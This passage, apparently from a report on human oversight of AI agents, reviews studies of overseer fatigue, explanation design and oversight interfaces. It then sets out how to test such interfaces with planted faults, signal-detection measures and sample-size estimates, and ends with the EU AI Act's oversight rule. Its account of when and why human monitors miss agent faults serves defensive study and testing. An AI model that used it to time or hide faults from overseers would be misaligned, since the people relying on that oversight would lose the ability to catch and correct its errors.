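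Accuracy on the tank task fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable automation. The students also agreed with the automation less as time went on, contrary to a common theory that tired people save effort by relying on it more. Because each tank decision had only two options and both accuracy and agreement fell, the students must have rejected more correct recommendations. Tired overseers may therefore miss an agent's real faults and also change work that was already correct.

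A chime can bring back someone whose attention has wandered, but it cannot restore their judgement. Breaks might restore it, and Wohleber et al. note that people in real monitoring jobs often take them. Letting people act on what they find may also help. In an earlier drone experiment that Wohleber et al. describe, performance did not decline over time when people could destroy a threat with a click.

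Students who felt more distressed did worse in the harder conditions, while their personalities made no difference. This suggests that employers should pay more attention to overseers' current state than to hiring for temperament. Wohleber et al. deliberately kept the workload low, and the students were earning course credit, so professionals with something at stake might perform well for longer.

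### Length and new concepts in explanations

People generally take longer to check a machine's recommendation when the rules explaining it are longer or introduce new concepts. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues found this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), where they gave people a set of rules, some facts and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In a follow-up, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people the most.

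A designer who shortens an explanation by inventing a term could make it slower to understand. A new overseer who reads "Three stale cells" has to learn that "stale" means the source is over a year old, while "Three prices are more than a year old" needs no definition. An experienced overseer who sees the term every day may prefer the short version.

More recent work also recommends adjusting explanations to the reader. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts engineers with the people who act on a model's predictions, such as road-safety managers. An engineer may think that a ranked list of influential variables explains a prediction well, but the manager wants to know whether the data hold up in all conditions and how taking some action would change the prediction. The paper proposes that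 an AI agent tailor explanations to each reader, which could save people effort but might also hide a fault.

### What an interface could do for eight tutors

People with enough memory and attention may still oversee a system badly if they find the work dull or pointless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops, each with three people from computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

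The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, how the AI reached its decisions and whether their work contributed anything. They also wanted to be able to consult other overseers. Faas and colleagues used a theory of what makes work satisfying to turn these wishes into twelve design considerations. The participants sketched interfaces on paper but did not use them.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then tried such ideas on real oversight work. Eight tutors on a statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

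The tutors found the workload manageable but the work boring and repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. In week nine, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

| Problem | Change | What happened |
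|---|---|---|
| Monotony | A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Most tutors valued it, but the work still felt repetitive |
| Isolation | A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community, yet most ratings of connection did not rise |
| Unclear performance | Comments on the tutors' own feedback | One tutor valued them but wanted them sooner and more often |
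| Unclear impact | One revision of the assistant's instructions | The purpose became clearer, but tutors still doubted that their comments mattered |
| No contact with students | Messages to a student's inbox | Some tutors felt more effective, but students could not reply |
| Difficult cases | A way to save conversations for later | Tutors used it little, partly to discuss cases with colleagues |

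Ratings of mastery, meaning how well people understand their role and how they are doing in it, rose for seven of the eight tutors. This is encouraging, but the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and no comparison group kept the old interface. The study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

The filter, the most popular feature, could hide mistakes. Eight tutors reading five conversations a week for 12 weeks would cover 480, while students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If tutors use the filter to pick the most interesting conversations, nobody may read the dull ones, and a fault that appears only in those could last all term. Including a few random conversations each week would reduce this risk but make the reading somewhat more boring.

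A better interface would not have solved other problems. The tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a display can show where overseers disagree, but that the teaching team has to decide how the assistant should behave. Similarly, a display could not have shown the tutors a steady effect from their comments, because the team acted on the comments only once.

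### Rules for a modest interface

These rules suit someone who oversees several agents alongside other work. Only the last draws partly on AI oversight.

| Rule | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spoken cues to a few seconds | Speak the outcome and the worst problem | Leahy and Sweller found that speech helped children only when passages were short |
| Keep a record in view | Show each agent's goal, assumptions and latest change | Drews and Musters found that interruptions hurt people with low capacity more |
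| Offer detail on request | Put sources and reasoning one step away, in familiar words | Narayanan and colleagues found that length and new concepts slowed people down |
| Play one signal at a time | Queue the sounds, with the most urgent first | Li and Walker's students answered only half the questions correctly after practice |
| Limit long watches and show results | Schedule breaks, and confirm when a correction takes effect | Wohleber et al. found that accuracy fell over two hours; the tutors wanted to see their impact |

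Offering detail on request works only if overseers think to ask. Those with lower working memory might ask least often because they tend to trust automation more. The first cue or the visible record should therefore include anything that could change the overseer's decision, such as an estimated price or a missing source, even if this makes it slightly longer.

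## Testing an oversight interface before relying on it

People can miss faults even when an interface follows all of these rules, so designers should test it with users before anyone relies on it. Most methods for such tests come from psychology, and tests of AI oversight have so far used only some of them.

### Planting faults

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People can reduce harm by taking over when an AI system fails, by detecting its errors, or by working with it so well that the two do better together than either would alone. Researchers can test takeovers by timing how long a person needs to get the system under control, and error detection by counting the errors people catch. To test whether the person and the AI do better together, they also have to measure each one alone. Most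 pairs may fail this last test, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Suppose a company wants to test a sound display for employees who supervise four agents while writing reports. The testers first list the faults that matter, such as an agent stalling or deleting the wrong file, and decide how soon an employee must respond to each. For example, an employee must notice a deletion before the backup expires, while the file can still be restored.

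They then plant these faults in recordings of real runs, so no real files are at risk. The recordings should also include harmless actions that look suspicious, such as deleting a temporary file. Otherwise, an employee who reported every deletion would get a perfect score.

The rate of faults in a test should be realistic. Chang and colleagues put two errors in every 16 marks, and half of the answers in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were wrong. High rates make a test shorter, but people who expect a fault at any moment may watch more closely than they would at work. If 1% of actions had faults, an employee who reviews 200 actions an hour would need ten hours to encounter 20 faults. Testers could instead show one or two faults to each of many people, as Anthropic did when it put a single dangerous command into each of 1,053 coding sessions.

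Employees should write their usual reports during the test, and the testers should score the reports and the monitoring separately. The reward for each task affects how people divide their attention. In pilot studies for Sidekick, people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty for a wrong mark was small and avoided using the agent when the penalty was large. Chang and colleagues chose a penalty between the two to encourage checking, so their results may not show how carefully people check when nobody scores their work.

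An eight-minute session, like those in the Sidekick experiment, is also too short for anyone to tire of an alert. The company should leave the display in place for several weeks, record when employees mute it, and plant a few faults near the end. Suppose employees catch 90% of faults with the sound on and 40% by glancing at a screen. If a third of them have muted the sound by week six, the team catches about 73% of faults, but testers who excluded those employees from the results would still report 90%.

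### Catching more faults by raising more alarms

People can catch more faults simply by reporting more actions. Watson and Sanderson found this response bias in their patient-monitoring research. Signal detection theory provides a measure, d′, that separates the bias from a person's real ability to detect faults. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

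A hit is a report of a real fault, and a false alarm is a report of a fault that isn't there. Signal detection theory assumes that every action arouses some suspicion and that people report an action when their suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty actions arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct actions arouse more than some faulty ones, so no threshold catches every fault without some false alarms.

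Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty actions and for sound ones, in standard deviations. Testers calculate it as before, by subtracting z(false-alarm rate) from z(hit rate). Bias, or c, shows where people set their threshold:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell faulty actions from correct ones. The measure c is negative when people lean towards reporting a fault and positive when they lean against it.

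Suppose the company's testers plant 100 faults among 1,000 actions and compare the new display with the old one. The new display's rates below come from a worked example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999).

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 69 | 93 |
| False alarms, out of 900 sound actions | 60 | 278 |
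| z(hit rate) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bias, c | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Employees catch more faults with the new display because they have become more willing to report one. Their d′ has not changed, so they are no better at recognising a fault. If the testers count only the faults caught, the display will seem much better, even though the company could have got the same result by telling people with the old display to be more suspicious.

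Catching the 24 extra faults brought 218 extra false alarms, or about nine per fault. That is worthwhile if a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed fault wastes a day's work, but not if every alarm stops an agent for an hour.

The distinction also affects how a company should respond when performance drops. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to report them. Encouraging those inspectors to report more could help, but it would not help people who could no longer tell faulty items from good ones. Radiologists often disagreed about the same X-ray, partly because their thresholds differed. They were taught to check all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Overseers could review an agent's actions in the same way.

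Separating hits from false alarms also shows that the new interface in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, where false alarms fell from two to none.

One weakness of d′ is that it assumes suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. Testers can't check this assumption with yes-or-no answers alone, but they can if they ask people to rate how likely each action is to be faulty. A perfect hit rate also makes d′ infinite, so testers who get one need a correction or a different measure.

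### When faults are rare

Even a sensitive overseer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, and the overseer reports 90% of the faulty actions and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound, so the overseer raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

This overseer has a d′ of 2.9, well above the 2.0 in the previous example. Most of the alarms are false only because sound actions far outnumber faulty ones. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, 72% of alarms would be real if one action in eight were faulty, as in the Sidekick experiment, and 95% if half were. A display could therefore seem trustworthy in a laboratory test with frequent faults, but produce mostly false alarms at work, where faults are rarer.

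At a fault rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program raises the alarm.

Testers should report hit and false-alarm rates so that a company can calculate what share of alarms would be real at its own fault rate. The calculation is accurate only if people behave the same way when faults are rarer than in the test, and they may not. Stanislaw and Todorov note that people in perception experiments are cautious about reporting swear words, partly because they do not expect to see any. Overseers who rarely see a fault might become cautious about reporting one for the same reason.

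### How many people a test needs

Small tests can detect only large differences. If everyone uses both displays, the number of people needed is roughly:

n = 2(1 − r) × 7.85 / g²

Here g is the true difference in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores with the two displays. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. When r is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 7.85 / g². For the two effects that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues estimated for accuracy and speed, it gives these numbers:

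| True difference | People needed if everyone uses both displays | People needed if each person uses one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (accuracy) | About 240 | About 970 |
| 0.65 (time to find an error) | About 20 | About 80 |

The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants, so a real improvement of 0.18 in accuracy would have had less than a one in ten chance of reaching statistical significance. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 or more. The researchers acknowledge the low statistical power and therefore report effect sizes with intervals. Pooling all participants' answers, with a standard correction for the zero count, would raise d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, but this apparently large gain depends on two judgements.

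The test needs fewer people if each person's scores with the different displays are strongly correlated. If that correlation (r) were 0.8, about 100 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.18. Giving each person more faults to judge can also help, because someone who judges only two wrong answers with each display can score only 0, 50 or 100%. Planning around an effect from a small study is risky. If the true effect on speed were half the estimate, the test would need four times as many people.

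Comparing two displays shows which is better, but not whether either is good enough. If overseers catch all 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, since people who miss 14% of faults would catch 20 in a row about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

Companies can save money by starting with cheap tests. A test with a few people in a quiet room can show that two sounds are too alike, and only designs that pass need a realistic trial. The enhanced oximeter tone, for example, was tested first in a quiet room and then in a simulated operation.

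### Comparing two interfaces fairly

The company might want to know whether its purpose-built sounds work better than its existing dashboard read aloud by a screen reader. Both versions should contain the same information. If the sounds indicate that an agent is stuck but dashboard users have to work it out from a log, the test mostly measures the effect of the program that detects stuck agents. Adding "Agent two is stuck" to the dashboard would solve this.

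The dashboard used for comparison also has to be well designed, with labelled controls and the most urgent agent listed first. The team that designed the sounds has little reason to improve the dashboard, so someone else should prepare it with a similar amount of time and money. Anyone who judges the results should not know which interface produced them.

Equal training time can leave people unequally prepared, because an experienced screen-reader user brings years of practice to the dashboard and none to the new sounds. One solution is to train people until they can identify, say, nine out of ten signals with each interface, and to report how long each took to learn as part of the comparison. Testers should then keep measuring for several sessions, because people may still be improving. If one interface is ahead but the gap keeps shrinking, the test needs to run longer.

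Half of the participants should start with each interface. *Supplementary Material Part A* reports that in the factory experiment, arithmetic scores with the display alone were lower when people used it last. If everyone had used the display alone last, the soundscape would have looked better than it was. Chang and colleagues varied the order of their three displays and had people work without an agent in the first and last sessions. Scores in those two sessions did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that fatigue or practice affected the results.

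When an interface has several new parts, as Sidekick did, the testers need versions that separate the parts' effects. To test a chime and a coloured window, they would compare four versions: one with neither, one with only the chime, one with only the colour, and one with both. If the chime helped only when the colour was absent, the company could leave the chime out. Testing all four versions takes more people, and a company choosing between two finished products may not need to do it. It can compare the products as they are, as long as it doesn't attribute the result to sound or sight alone.

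### Measures that mislead

| Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Preference | People may prefer whatever takes the least effort, including the effort of checking |
| Usability score | A light that is always green is very easy to use |
| Confidence | It can rise when people miss errors, as it did with the redesigned agent trace |
| Speed alone | The fastest way to review an agent is to approve everything |
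| Percentage correct | If 1% of actions are faulty, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time |

People sometimes prefer the display they use most accurately. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's work, people liked the specification best and were also most accurate with it. They liked the full trace least, but the eight people asked which display best supported checking ranked the trace first on average. People may want a different display for catching mistakes than for everyday use.

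General questionnaires can miss an improvement too. Participants in the Sidekick experiment rated the three displays similarly for trust, confidence and ease of use, though they left just over half as many errors with Sidekick. They rated Sidekick higher for noticing errors in time to intervene, so specific questions about monitoring may be more useful than general ones.

Average response time can be misleading when it includes only the errors people found. Suppose that with an old display, people find easy errors in two minutes and an equal number of hard ones in six, for an average of four. With a new display, they still find the easy errors in two minutes but miss all the hard ones. The average drops to two minutes, although nobody has become faster. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the time for all actions alongside the hit and false-alarm rates.

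### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
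- remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article does not specify a modality or a minimum rate of detection.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. These dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

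No finished European standard yet sets out how to test an oversight interface for this purpose. A draft, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on alerts, overload and the time people have to react, and one called "Testing for automation bias". That section is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

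A provider could use a checklist, an experiment or both to try to show that it complies with human oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, or that someone has told overseers about automation bias, without showing that oversight works. An experiment can show this, but it takes money and expertise, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it may need repeating whenever the system or its overseers change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear answer. For an interface meant to help people notice faults, a checklist is unlikely to be enough, because only a test that includes faults can measure how many of them people miss.
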